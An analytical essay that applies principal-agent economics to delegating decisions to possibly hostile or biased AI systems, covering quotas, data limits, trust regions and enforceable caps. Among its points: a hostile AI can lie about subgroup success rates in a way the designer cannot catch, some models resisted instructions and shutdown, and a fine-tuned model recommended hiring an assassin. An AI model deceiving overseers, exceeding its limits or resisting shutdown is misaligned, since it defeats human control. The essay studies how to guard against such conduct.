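The owner in the store model knew her manager's bias, or at least how large it could be. The designer of an AI system may not even know whether the system is trying to help. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) models an extreme case, in which the AI is either aligned and does the best it can for the designer, or hostile and does the worst it can. The designer has to set limits on the AI's discretion without knowing which type it is.

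In the model, an AI decides whether to give patients a risky treatment. The designer's payoff rises by 1 for each patient the treatment helps, falls by 1 for each patient it harms, and doesn't change for patients who go untreated. Patients fall into groups, by age for instance, and the designer knows what share of each group the treatment would help. The AI also sees other data, such as scans or genetic markers, which may reveal which patients it would help. Because the designer doesn't know what the data reveal, nobody can check the AI's choices patient by patient.

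The designer can still set a quota, fixing the share of each group that gets the treatment while the AI picks the patients. The designer can also limit how much the AI's data reveals about any patient.

### Why a quota trades gain for loss one for one

Suppose the treatment would help 40 per cent of a group. Without the AI, the designer's best choice is to treat nobody, which gives a payoff of 0. If the AI sees all the data and picks 40 per cent of the group, an aligned AI picks exactly the patients who benefit, and the payoff per member of the group is 0.4. A hostile AI picks only patients whom the treatment harms, and the payoff is −0.4.

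If the treatment would help 60 per cent of a group and harm the rest, the designer's best choice without the AI is to treat everyone, for a payoff of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. With a quota of 60 per cent, an aligned AI achieves 0.6. A hostile AI treats the 40 per cent who would be worse off and fills the remaining 20 per cent with patients who benefit, for a payoff of 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2.

| Share the treatment helps | Payoff without the AI | Best case with the AI | Worst case with the AI |
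|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

In both groups, relying on the AI raises the best case by 0.4 and lowers the worst case by 0.4. Without the AI, the designer makes the same choice for everyone in a group, so the AI affects the payoff only through the patients for whom it chooses differently. Each of those patients raises the payoff by 1 if the AI is right and lowers it by 1 if the AI is wrong. A stricter quota reduces both the gain and the loss. For example, if the AI may treat only 20 per cent of the first group, the payoff is 0.2 at best and −0.2 at worst.

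Fudenberg and Liang plot the best-case payoff against the worst-case payoff and call the set of undominated choices the risk-reward frontier. A choice is undominated if no other choice raises one payoff without lowering the other. When the AI sees everything, the frontier is a straight line with a slope of −1, even when groups are combined. If the two groups above are equally large, ignoring the AI gives a payoff of 0.1 in both cases, and relying on it in both groups gives 0.5 in the best case and −0.3 in the worst. Relying on it in only one group gives 0.3 and −0.1, whichever group that is, so the designer has no reason to start with one rather than the other.

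The designer's choice depends on η (eta), the weight placed on the worst case, with the remaining 1 − η placed on the best case. Both cases can arise from the same patients and data if only the AI's aim differs, so η can stand for the probability that the AI is hostile. If the designer can only set quotas, they should rely on the AI everywhere when η is below 1/2 and nowhere when it is above.

Quotas do limit the damage. Without them, an AI could harm 60 per cent of the first group, for a payoff of −0.6. An earlier draft of the paper, Fudenberg and Liang (2025), which had no quotas, had this problem. In that draft, the AI reports how the data relate to success, and the designer treats any patient whose reported chance of success is at least one half. A hostile AI can claim that the treatment helps two-thirds of a subgroup containing 60 per cent of the patients, when it helps none of them.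 The claim agrees with the known average of 40 per cent, so the designer can't catch the lie.

### Limiting what the AI can learn

A hostile AI does damage by using the data to find patients whom the treatment would harm. The designer can hinder it by supplying only data that leave every patient's estimated chance of success at or above some minimum.

If the minimum is set at 0.2 in the group where the treatment helps 40 per cent, the most informative data identify 25 per cent of the group as certain to benefit and leave everyone else with a 20 per cent chance. With a quota of 25 per cent, an aligned AI achieves a payoff of 0.25. The worst a hostile AI can do is treat patients with a 20 per cent chance, losing 0.6 on each, for a payoff of −0.15. Compared with full data, the designer gives up 0.15 if the AI is aligned and saves 0.25 if it is hostile.

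Adding a maximum would be a mistake. If the data keep every patient's chance of benefiting between 0.2 and 0.8, the quota that gets the most from an aligned AI is one-third, and the payoff is 0.2 if the AI is aligned and −0.2 if it is hostile. The designer could get the same payoffs with full data and a quota of 20 per cent. Proof that a patient will benefit is valuable to an aligned AI but nearly useless to a hostile one, which can only leave that patient untreated, as the designer would have done anyway.

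In groups where the treatment usually works, the designer would treat everyone without the AI, so the danger is that a hostile AI withholds treatment from patients who need it. For these groups, the designer may allow data that prove a patient would be harmed, but should not allow data that prove a patient would benefit. For the 60 per cent group, a maximum of 0.8 with no minimum gives 0.45 or 0.05, compared with 0.2 without the AI. Fudenberg and Liang prove that the best limits always have this one-sided form.

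The best minimum follows from a short calculation. Let p be the share of the group that the treatment helps, with p below 1/2, and let τ (tau) be the minimum. The quota is (p − τ)/(1 − τ), the largest share of patients that the data could show to be certain successes. Each patient treated is worth 1 if the AI is aligned and 2τ − 1 if it is hostile, so the designer's weighted payoff is

[(p − τ)/(1 − τ)] × [1 − 2η(1 − τ)].

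This is largest at

τ = 1 − √((1 − p)/(2η)),

or at zero if the formula gives a negative number. If it gives p or more, the designer should ignore the AI. For a group with p = 0.4, the results are as follows.

| Weight on the worst case, η | Best minimum | Best case | Worst case | Weighted payoff | Weighted payoff with a quota alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.400 | −0.400 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
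| 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.307 | −0.225 | 0.094 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.225 | −0.124 | 0.051 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.151 | −0.063 | 0.023 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.39 | 0.020 | −0.005 | 0.0004 | 0 |

With the right data, the AI is worth using even when it is more likely hostile than not, up to a probability of 5/6. But the gain is already close to zero at η = 0.8, where the AI chooses treatment for 2 per cent of the group. A designer who had to pay anything for the AI at that point would not use it.

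### Why reliance starts with near toss-ups

Once the designer chooses the best data for each group, the groups are no longer interchangeable, and Fudenberg and Liang show that the designer should rely on the AI first in groups whose success rate is near one half. One of their examples has three age groups. The last column comes from their formula, under which the designer relies on the AI as long as η is below 1/(1 + 2|p − 1/2|).

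| Age | Success rate | Rely on the AI if η is below |
|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 4/9 | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 7/10 | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 1/10 | 0.56 |

This is because the minimum cannot exceed the group's average. Under the tightest limits, a hostile AI therefore does about as badly as someone who picks patients at random. Among the over-75s, picking at random loses 0.8 per patient on average, so the designer risks at least 0.8 for each unit of possible gain. This risk can fall to 0.2 in a group with a success rate of 0.4, and almost to zero in a group with a success rate of 0.5.

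The toss-up point is one half because a harmful treatment does as much harm as a successful one does good. If the harm is four times the benefit, treatment is worthwhile only above a success rate of 0.8. For a group with a success rate of 0.4, the highest tolerable probability that the AI is hostile then falls from 5/6 to 1/3. If the harm is a hundred times the benefit, that probability falls below 2 per cent.

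### Can a designer limit data in one direction only?

Fudenberg and Liang assume that the supply of possible data is rich enough for the designer to pick any minimum and maximum. They acknowledge that these limits are abstract and suggest deriving feasible ones from the properties of real data. The one-sided limit is the hardest part to achieve, because if the designer doesn't know what a reading means, any reading that might prove a patient would benefit might equally prove that the patient would be harmed.

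Adding random noise does not solve this. Suppose the noise ensures that no reading is more than four times as likely in one kind of patient as in the other. In the 40 per cent group, a patient's chance of success stays between 0.14 and 0.73. The quota that gets the most from an aligned AI yields a gain of 0.20 if the AI is aligned and a loss of 0.31 if it is misaligned, which is worse than a quota of 20 per cent with full data. Fudenberg and Liang mention privacy-preserving transformations as a way to restrict inputs, but a transformation that blurs evidence equally in both directions would make the outcome worse here.

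The designer needs some prior knowledge of which outcome a piece of information favors. For example, a hospital might know from pharmacology that a marker guarantees success, while its absence is weak evidence. It could show the AI that marker and withhold a scan nobody can interpret.

### Advice that is honest only some of the time

The principal may prefer to keep the decision and use the AI as an adviser. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) study an adviser who tells the truth with a known probability and otherwise may say anything. The principal picks the rule that serves her best if the untruthful adviser always sends the most damaging message. They explain that she plans for this case because she can't rule out any output, even if she doesn't think the AI is out to harm her.

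Her best rule has a "trust region", a set of reported beliefs that she takes at face value. If a report falls outside the region, she acts as though the adviser had reported the closest belief on its edge. When there are only two states, the region is an interval around her prior belief.

The store example shows how wide it should be. Suppose the market will turn out either weak (0) or strong (1), and the AI reports the probability that it will be strong. An honest estimate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. With squared losses as before, an owner who fully trusted her adviser would build a store as large as the reported probability. If the adviser is honest with probability α, above one half, the upper end h of the trust region solves

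α(1 − h)² = (1 − α)(h − 1/4).

The left side is her gain from raising h slightly when an honest adviser reports a strong market. The right side is her loss from the same change when a dishonest adviser exaggerates a weak market. By symmetry, the lower end is 1 − h.

| Probability that the adviser is honest | Reports taken at face value |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | None: she builds 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
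| 0.8 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 to 0.92 |

Even an owner who is 99 per cent sure that her adviser is honest should treat a report of certainty as a probability of 0.92. The stores she might build range from a floor to a cap, as if she had let the adviser choose within those limits. She doesn't have to commit to this rule in advance, because Dworczak and Smolin prove that it is also her best response to each report, given how a dishonest adviser would behave.

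With two states, the adviser is worthless unless it is honest more than half the time. With many states, it can be useful even if it is honest much less often. If one of ten equally likely faults has stopped a machine and the owner can repair only one, her own guess is right a tenth of the time. Following the AI's diagnosis is better if the AI is honest more than a tenth of the time, because when it lies she loses only the small chance she had of guessing right.

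Fudenberg and Liang's designer also faces two states, success or harm, yet gains from an AI that is probably hostile because a quota limits how many people are treated. In another of their examples, the treatment helps 4/9 of a group and the AI is hostile with probability 5/8. With full data and a quota of 4/9, the expected payoff is −1/9. If the designer limits the data so that everyone's estimated chance of success is at least 1/3, and sets a quota of 1/6, the expected payoff is 1/36. If the designer keeps the data limit but drops the quota and treats everyone the AI recommends, a hostile AI recommends the five-sixths of the group with the lower chance of success, and the expected payoff is −1/9 again. The designer therefore needs both limits to gain in this example.

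### Trusting an agent with everything or with one thing

So far the AI has faced one kind of decision. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when a principal should delegate many kinds of decisions. Their answer depends on the agent's values, the accuracy of its beliefs and its reach (the options and problems it has access to).

The conditions under which a principal should be willing to delegate every problem to an agent are extremely demanding. Even if the agent shares her values, she must trust its beliefs completely. If she learns that it expects some quantity to be at least t, she must expect at least t herself. If their values may differ, the agent must share any preference between two acts that she would have after learning exactly what it believes and wants. Otherwise, there is a problem that offers just those two acts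 when the agent has those beliefs and wants, and gives the same result whatever anyone chooses when it does not. The agent would pick the wrong act, so she would do better to choose for herself.

A manager with any steady bias fails this test. If he can choose between a builder who fits each store exactly to demand and one who makes each store larger than that by the amount of the manager's bias, he picks the second. The owner knows, without any market research, that the first is better.

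He may still be worth trusting with a narrower choice. If the only sizes available are 0.25 and 0.75, demand is uniform, and his bias is 0.2, he picks the larger store whenever demand is above 0.3. The owner then loses 0.041 on average, compared with 0.146 if she picks one of the two sizes herself.

Herrmann and colleagues make the same point about beliefs. Someone who thinks the chance of rain is 0.5 will be offered a bet that pays 1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't know yet. Her adviser always states a probability of either 0.6 or 0.4, but she knows that he is too timid and that it always rains when he says 0.6 and never when he says 0.4. She should let him decide whatever the price. If it is between 0.4 and 0.6, he takes the bet exactly when it will win, and at other prices he does what she would have done without knowing his opinion. But at a price of 0.9 he turns down the bet even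 when he says 0.6, and she would take it if she knew he had said that, so she couldn't trust him with every decision.

For an agent that will face a range of problems, they propose a score. Each problem is a gamble to accept or reject, and rejecting it brings no gain or loss. The score is the expected losses from gambles wrongly accepted, plus the expected gains missed by wrongly rejecting gambles, minus the expected gains from gambles rightly accepted, so lower is better. The principal works out her own score on the gambles she would face and the agent's score on the gambles it would face, and delegates if the agent's score is no higher than hers.

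In one example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, and both open any box whose average content isn't negative. Alice can reach three boxes and Bob can reach five, and each of them is equally likely to face any box within their reach.

| Box | Equally likely contents | Choice | Mistakes | Gains | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | −6, 3, 9 | Open | 2.00 | 4.00 | Both |
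| A₂ | −8, −4, 12 | Open | 4.00 | 4.00 | Both |
| A₃ | −10, 2, 3 | Leave shut | 1.67 | 0 | Both |
| A₄ | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Open | 0 | 2.50 | Bob |
| A₅ | 5, 5, 5 | Open | 0 | 5.00 | Bob |

Alice's average mistake is 2.56 and her average gain is 2.67, for a score of −0.11. Bob's figures are 1.53 and 3.10, for a score of −1.57, so Alice should delegate. Bob's advantage comes entirely from his reach. Even if Bob were misaligned and kept 1 from every box he handled, Alice would still do better by delegating.

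The score is flawed when the two parties face different gambles. It counts a missed gain as a mistake and also leaves it out of the gains, so it penalises an agent for being offered gambles that could pay off but that it rightly declines. Suppose Alice always gets a box worth 1, for a score of −1. Half the time Bob gets a box worth 3, and half the time he gets one containing −10 or 8, which he sensibly leaves shut. His average payoff is 1.5, yet his score is 0.5, which is worse than Alice's, so under the rule Alice should not delegate. Comparing expected payoffs avoids this problem, and in the five-box example it leads to the same conclusion as the score, with 0.67 for Alice and 1.90 for Bob.

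In another of their examples, expected payoffs also show how an agent's different values can offset its greater accuracy. A box contains −5, 3 or 8, and Alice, who knows nothing more, always opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob first learns one value that the box doesn't contain. If he shared her values, she would get 2.33 on average by letting him decide. But he values every outcome either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability, which reduces her average to 1.92. His knowledge adds 0.33 to her average and his misalignment subtracts 0.42, so she should keep the decision.

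Herrmann and colleagues note that a principal gains by delegating even to an agent that wants to hurt her if the worst option available to the agent is better for her than her own best option. But an agent with dangerous options can do harm that she never could, which is a reason to restrict those options. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) shows that when she cannot restrict them, she can still screen out or discipline a misaligned AI as reliably as she likes by committing to test it enough times, using tests it cannot tell from the real task.

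### Limits that suit both a biased and a hostile agent

A designer who plans for a hostile AI may be guarding against the wrong danger. Fudenberg and Liang say that a misaligned AI need not be malicious, but in their model it always does the most harm it can. An AI with an unrelated aim, such as filling hospital beds, might pick patients as if at random. With full data and a quota of 40 per cent in the 40 per cent group, the payoff would then be −0.08, compared with −0.4 under a hostile AI.

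The choice of design depends on whether a misaligned AI is indifferent or hostile. If the AI has an even chance of being misaligned, full data yield an expected 0.16 when misaligned means indifferent and zero when it means hostile. The cautious limits in the table above (a minimum of 0.23 and a quota of about 23 per cent) yield 0.09 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. Fudenberg and Liang leave partly aligned AIs to future work.

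The older models assume a steady bias, so a cap is enough. An owner facing a hostile agent also needs a floor. Suppose stores can have any size from 0 to 1 and demand is uniform. The AI has a steady bias of 0.2 with probability 0.9, and otherwise builds whichever permitted size is furthest from the right one. The losses below come from direct calculation.

| Permitted sizes | Loss if biased | Loss if hostile | Expected loss |
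|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.035 | 0.583 | 0.090 |
| 0 to 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.461 | 0.073 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.323 | 0.059 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.034 | 0.223 | 0.053 |
| 0.5 only | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

A floor of 0.2 does no harm if the AI is merely biased, because such an AI never wants a smaller store, and it cuts the loss from a hostile AI by almost a third. The best interval is 0.3 to 0.7. If the probability of hostility is 46 per cent or more, the owner should fix the size herself. An enforced interval is therefore sensible under both assumptions, though fear of hostility makes it narrower and adds a floor to the cap. A penalty written into the objective would work only on a biased AI, because a hostile one would ignore it.

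Quotas are also worth having in either case, but they help much more when the AI wants to treat too many patients yet ranks them correctly. That AI fills a quota of 40 per cent with the patients who would benefit most. With a hostile AI, the quota only limits how many patients suffer.

Limits on data are harder to justify, because they make an agent with a steady bias less useful. The AI that ranks patients correctly would yield 0.4 with full data but at most 0.23 under the cautious limits. Even on Fudenberg and Liang's assumptions, the designer of a system for the 40 per cent group should withhold data only if the probability that the AI is hostile exceeds 30 per cent. The threshold falls to 12 per cent if harm counts four times as much as benefit, so the case for withholding data is strongest where mistakes would do serious harm.

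In both approaches, the designer should delegate most readily where it knows least about what to do. In the store model, head office should give the manager more freedom in towns it hardly knows. In the treatment model, the designer relies on the AI first where the known success rate gives the least guidance on whether to treat. A designer who already has a good default has less to gain from the knowledge of a biased or hostile agent, and more to lose by letting the agent depart from that default.

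## Whether the assumptions hold for people and for AI

The store owner has several advantages that a real principal may lack. Her limits prevent more harm from the manager's bias than they cause by leaving some of his information unused. She can specify exactly which stores he may build, he cannot build any others, she keeps to what she has announced, and his bias never changes. Field evidence on people mostly concerns the first advantage.

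### What discretion is worth in practice

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that recruited for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms gave their hiring managers the results of an online test, which rated 48 per cent of applicants green (high potential), 32 per cent yellow and 20 per cent red. Managers could still hire whomever they liked. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25 per cent longer than those hired without it. This matters because the median worker leaves after 99 days, several weeks of which are spent in paid training.

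A manager might overrule the test because he learned something in an interview, or because he liked an applicant for reasons that do not help the firm. Either would lead to more exceptions, so we cannot tell from the number of exceptions which it was. How long his recruits stay is more informative. If managers mostly overrule the test on good information, those who do it often should end up with better workers.

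Hoffman and colleagues measured exceptions by counting, for each applicant a manager hired, the better-rated applicants left unhired. They then divided the total by the largest total possible. Suppose a manager has six green applicants and four lower-rated yellow ones for three jobs, and hires two greens and a yellow. He has passed over four greens for one yellow, so his count is 4. If he had hired three yellows, he would have passed over six greens for each, and the count would have been 18. His exception rate is therefore 4/18, or 22 per cent, which is also the average in the data.

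Among 445 managers, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired workers who stayed for about 6 per cent less time, even when the managers worked at the same location and chose from similar applicants. These managers did not seem to be accepting shorter stays in return for better work. Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that exceptions raised output per hour in the six firms that recorded it.

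This was not an experiment, and the data do not record job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned him down would appear to have overruled the test. The result holds when there were at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes this explanation less likely. In another check, green applicants whom a manager first passed over and later hired stayed 14 per cent longer than the reds he had hired ahead of them. They stayed only 4 per cent longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, and that estimate is imprecise. These comparisons may make the test look somewhat better than it is, because they leave out the greens who were never hired, who may have been worse.

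A cap on the number of exceptions fits this evidence better than a ban. Managers who make many exceptions probably make too many, but comparing managers doesn't show how a firm would do if it allowed none. Hoffman and colleagues note that Frankel found conditions under which a cap is optimal in a related model.

Environmental inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat gave the opposite result. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with a regulator that lacked the staff to inspect every plant as often as the rules required and chose which ones to inspect. A project summary of the same name by J-PAL, a research centre for field experiments, describes the design. Of 960 highly polluting plants, 481 were randomly assigned extra inspections, with one in the first quarter of the year and a 66 per cent chance of another in each later quarter. This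 more than doubled the number of inspections, but the regulator could not choose which plants got the extra ones.

Compliance rose only slightly. The random visits turned up fewer extreme violators than the regulator's own visits. Duflo and colleagues then used the experiment to estimate a model of how the regulator chose its targets. Half of the plants could expect less than one visit a year, while those the regulator thought dirtiest might get ten. In simulations, the inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. If the effects add up, doubling the number of inspections by adding random ones would increase the reduction by only a third. The factor of three comes from the model and not directly from the experiment. Duflo and colleagues also find that the regulator had poor information about pollution, so even a badly informed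 agent can choose targets much better than chance.

In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat (2021) ran an experiment with 600 procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan. They shifted authority over purchases from the officials who monitored spending to some of the officers. Autonomy lowered prices by 9 per cent without lowering quality, and it helped most where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article on the experiment, suggests combining greater autonomy with rigorous audits after the purchase.

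The three studies differ in what replaced the agent's judgement. In the hiring firms it would have been a test that predicted how long workers stayed. In Gujarat it was a random draw, which contained no information about the plants. In Punjab it was another official, who had aims of his own.

The store model accounts for the first two cases. Suppose the manager's bias is 0.2 and head office commissions a survey that narrows the range of possible demand from 1 to 0.5. The loss from deciding without him falls from 0.083 to 0.021, while full discretion still loses 0.040. A good test can therefore make full discretion worse than none, even though the manager's knowledge and bias haven't changed. The best cap now loses 0.019, so he should still have a little freedom. Punjab breaks the model's assumption that whoever applies the limit shares the owner's interests, as did the finance director who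 set the cap too low, on a smaller scale. When such people apply the limit, one that seems right in theory can be worse than none, but an agent should still have more freedom where the principal knows less.

There is less evidence for AI systems. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky in which letting an AI decide alone whenever it was confident enough, and involving people otherwise, was close to optimal. This limit on discretion gave up little information, but fact-checking mainly tests accuracy, and the AI had no obvious reason to favor a particular answer. In Overman and Bayati's software experiment, where the agent sometimes had instructions to do harm, the limits removed useful work almost as fast as they removed flaws. Whether a limit can remove flaws and keep useful work seems to depend more on the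 overseer's information than on the form of the limit.

### Actions nobody listed

An owner who lets a manager build any store of up to 3,000 square metres has not specified where to build it or what the manager may promise the town council. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares such gaps with those in an AI system's reward function. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world. Nobody writes one, because people cannot foresee every circumstance, drafting takes effort, and courts cannot verify some of the things that matter. Reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons. Designers overlook side effects, run short of engineering time, and want some things that no known training technique can achieve.

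Some gaps are deliberate. Two firms that expect to know more next year may leave a contract clause open and plan to renegotiate it, just as a designer may plan to revise an AI system's reward after watching the system work.

A human manager fills most of the gaps in his instructions without being asked. He knows that permission to build a store does not include permission to bribe the planning officer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield stress how much human contracts rely on law and custom to supply unwritten terms, and they propose research on AI systems that could draw on these too. Until such systems exist, an AI will infer fewer unwritten limits from a list of permitted actions than a manager would.

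The problem remains even though a delegation set excludes everything it does not mention, because any description short enough to write down covers many different actions. Suppose the owner caps stores at 0.8 and the manager, whose bias is 0.2, realises he can lease the building next door. When demand is above 0.6, he builds 0.8 and leases the rest of the space he wants. The store is therefore 0.2 too large in every market, as it would be with no cap, and the owner also pays extra for the lease. If each unit of leased space adds 0.25 to her loss, the lease adds 0.020 on average, so she loses 0.060, compared with 0.040 without the cap.

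A more capable agent is more likely to think of the lease, which bears on an argument the economist Robin Hanson makes in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, published on Overcoming Bias. Hanson was answering Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who had described a future in which AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or a low number of complaints, while people gradually lose control. Hanson takes this to mean that people would end up worse off because their agents had become more capable. He replies that economists have studied agents extensively and have not found that smarter ones cause more trouble, other things being equal. He adds that economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses in them are still only modest. He doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch would do better by choosing a less capable minister to run her kingdom.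 In his view, those who think AI is different need to argue for it.

In these models, a perfectly rational agent chooses the best option from a set that the principal also knows. Very few models have a principal who understands the situation less well than her agent does, and fewer still let him take actions that she has never thought of. So the modest losses Hanson points to come from models that leave out the situation people fear. Adding it is easy but teaches us little, because a principal who overlooks a disastrous action will suffer from it more or less by assumption. People disagree about how likely she is to overlook one, and agency models can't settle that disagreement.

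One could make the same complaint about any theory, since all of them leave something out. Hanson's argument is still right that an agent who knows the state better is more useful to the principal, but it may not hold for an agent who can do more things. With the figures above, a cap of 0.8 is worth having only if the chance that the manager thinks of the lease is below about 35 per cent. The young monarch should want a minister who understands the kingdom well, but she has reason to worry about one who can also raise an army without her noticing.

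So if the description of the actions is incomplete, the owner can no longer be sure that a cap of 1 − b is never worse than full discretion. The reasoning behind the cap still applies to whatever the cap does cover, and it supports limits on things that an agent cannot easily replace, such as total spending, over limits on one feature of the result.

### Limits an agent can break

In the standard model the manager cannot exceed his cap, but governments often exceed theirs. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022) studies a government that is biased towards spending and alone knows how much the country needs to spend. Society can set a deficit limit, but the government can break it, and the only deterrent is a limited penalty that also hurts society. Under a condition on the distribution of needs, the best rule is still a deficit limit, with the largest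 possible penalty for any breach. The government should break the limit in extreme circumstances if and only if the penalties are weak and such circumstances are rare.

The store model shows why. Suppose breaking the cap leads to a dispute in which the manager and the owner each lose K. With a bias of 0.2 and a cap of 0.8, the manager most wants to break the cap when demand is 1, where he loses 0.4², or 0.16, by obeying it. If K is at least 0.16, he always obeys. If K is only 0.04, he obeys until demand reaches 0.8, and above that he builds what he wants and accepts the dispute. The owner then loses 0.043, slightly more than with no cap.

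She does better by raising the cap until he is willing to obey it. With uniform demand, the best cap is 1 + b − √K, or 1 − b if that is larger.

| Cost of a breach to each party, K | Best cap | Owner's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.040 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 0.038 |
| 0.04 | 1.0 | 0.035 |
| 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.031 |
| 0.16 or more | 0.8 | 0.029 |

Now suppose that one market in a hundred has demand of 3, and K is still 0.04. The lowest cap that the manager would always obey is 3, which is useless in ordinary markets and leaves the owner with a loss of 0.040. If she keeps the cap at 1 and lets him break it in the rare market, she loses 0.035. A good rule can therefore be one that the manager breaks in an emergency, so the owner cannot infer from a single breach that the limit was a mistake or that the manager is worse than she thought.

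This kind of enforcement requires an agent with something to lose. Hadfield and Koh discuss giving AI agents legal personhood so that people could sue them. The agents would then need assets that a court could seize, and the penalty K could not exceed the value of those assets. If an AI agent has no assets and no aim that a penalty would frustrate, K is zero and a limit it could break would have no effect, so its operators have to make the forbidden actions impossible.

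Hadfield and Koh think it is unclear how reliably users will be able to control what an AI agent can do, especially as instructions become more general. They also cite experiments in which AI models resisted human instructions and attempts to shut them down.

If the agent has a steady bias, an unreliable limit is still better than none. A cap of 0.8 that fails in one market out of ten, regardless of demand, gives a loss of 0.030, against 0.029 for one that never fails. But an owner who trusts such a cap too much may delegate to someone she would otherwise have kept away from the decision. With a bias of 0.4, the best cap gives a loss of 0.075 if it never fails, a little less than the 0.083 she would lose by choosing the size herself. If it fails more than about 10 per cent of the time, she should choose the size herself. With a hostile agent she can tolerate even fewer failures, because she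 loses much more than b² when the cap fails.

### Limits that competition wears down

An owner may also relax a limit that she could have enforced. Concern for her reputation with later managers may keep her from doing so, but an AI developer also faces competition, which may push it to relax its limits.

Limiting impact takes computing power and engineering time. TurnTrout's four-number rule also takes longer to produce a useful system, because it starts from a very strict setting. A rival who starts with a loose setting, or leaves out the impact measure, gets a useful system sooner.

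The ceiling on impact in the store model shows how strong this pressure could be. With a bias of 0.2, and overreach counting nine times as much as falling short, the best ceiling was 0.4. Suppose that every shortfall now also sends customers to a competitor, so that it counts s times as much to the developer as before. The developer's best ceiling becomes

c = 1 − b√(w/s),

where w is the weight on overreach. If s is 4, the ceiling rises from 0.4 to 0.7. The customers who leave are a loss to the developer but not to society, since someone else serves them. Judged by the original weights, the loss rises from 0.168 to 0.213, which is more than the 0.188 that a fixed action would lose. The developer in this example bears the full harm from overreach and still chooses a ceiling that makes delegation worse than no delegation.

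The problem is worse if a single lapse could be catastrophic. Suppose ten developers each have a 95 per cent chance of keeping to a safe ceiling in any year, independently of the others and of other years. The chance that all ten do so is 60 per cent in the first year and 8 per cent over five years. Even a perfect impact measure would not change these figures, which is one reason to doubt how much such measures can achieve alone.

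A limit on the impact of each action can also fail even if everybody keeps to it. In Christiano's scenario, as Overcoming Bias quotes it, there may be no one moment at which people agree that things have gone wrong. Companies please their customers a little less honestly each year, and regulators gradually lose control. No single action need have a large impact, so a limit on each one would permit them all. The designer would need to limit their total impact, as with the cap on the total size of many stores. It is hard to say who could set such a limit when many different companies take the actions.

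In the store model, only the owner's interests count, so the model merges two questions that *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) separates. An AI system has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals, and social alignment if its goals take account of everyone it affects. In one of the paper's examples, a developer builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement, finds that it greatly increases political polarisation, and does not change it. The system is directly aligned but not socially aligned. A limit chosen by the operator would protect only the operator, so Korinek and Balwit look to laws, norms and regulation to protect everyone else.

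Regulation could restore commitment by taking the decision to relax a limit away from the developer. Hadfield and Koh suggest that governments might license AI agents for particular kinds of work, after training and tests that meet a minimum standard. But they note that while regulators can test a finished car, evaluating an advanced AI model also requires information about its data and training, which firms keep secret. Firms might also manipulate what they disclose, as banks do with stress tests. The regulator would then be a principal who knows little about the system and even less about why the developer chose a particular limit.

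A principal who cannot commit can still learn a little from a moderately biased agent's advice. But a cap ranked above both full discretion and a fixed size on the assumption that it would still be in force when it began to bind. Competitive pressure to remove it is strongest then, because that is when the limit hurts the developer most.

### Changing the agent's aims

Restricting the manager makes sense if his bias cannot change. If it can, the owner could instead reduce the bias and leave him free. Suppose his bias is 0.2. The best cap lowers her loss from 0.040 to 0.029, and so would reducing the bias by about 14 per cent, to 0.171. Halving the bias would lower the loss to 0.010. With a bias of 0.4, the cap is worth as much as a 32 per cent reduction in bias, so limits compare better with reducing bias when the agent is badly biased.

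Korinek and Balwit point out that people do change one another's aims, as when parents try to give their children good values or managers and military leaders try to inspire loyalty. In their account, economists study incentives because a principal can usually do little to change what a human agent wants, whereas the designer of an AI system can try to give it the right goals from the start. They also argue that delegation succeeds only if the agent has enough discretion to use its abilities, and that this discretion causes trouble only when the agent's aims are wrong. On this view, correcting the agent's aims is better than restricting its discretion, because restrictions make it less useful.

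The hiring study offers some tentative evidence that people's mistakes can shrink too. The benefit of the test seemed to grow in the quarters after its introduction, which Hoffman and colleagues took to mean that managers were learning to use it. They suggest that firms could give managers more feedback on how their recruits turned out. That might help a manager who misjudges applicants, though not one who knowingly hires his friends.

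Training changes an AI system's behaviour much more directly, but it may not produce the change the designer intended. Hadfield and Koh cite a case in which a language model trained to write insecure code also recommended that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin. They report conflicting evidence on whether such models have stable preferences. If a system's aims vary with the situation in unknown ways, b is not a single number, and the averaging rule cannot be applied. Results that require only an upper limit on the bias, such as He and colleagues' random rule, still apply if the designer can find that limit.

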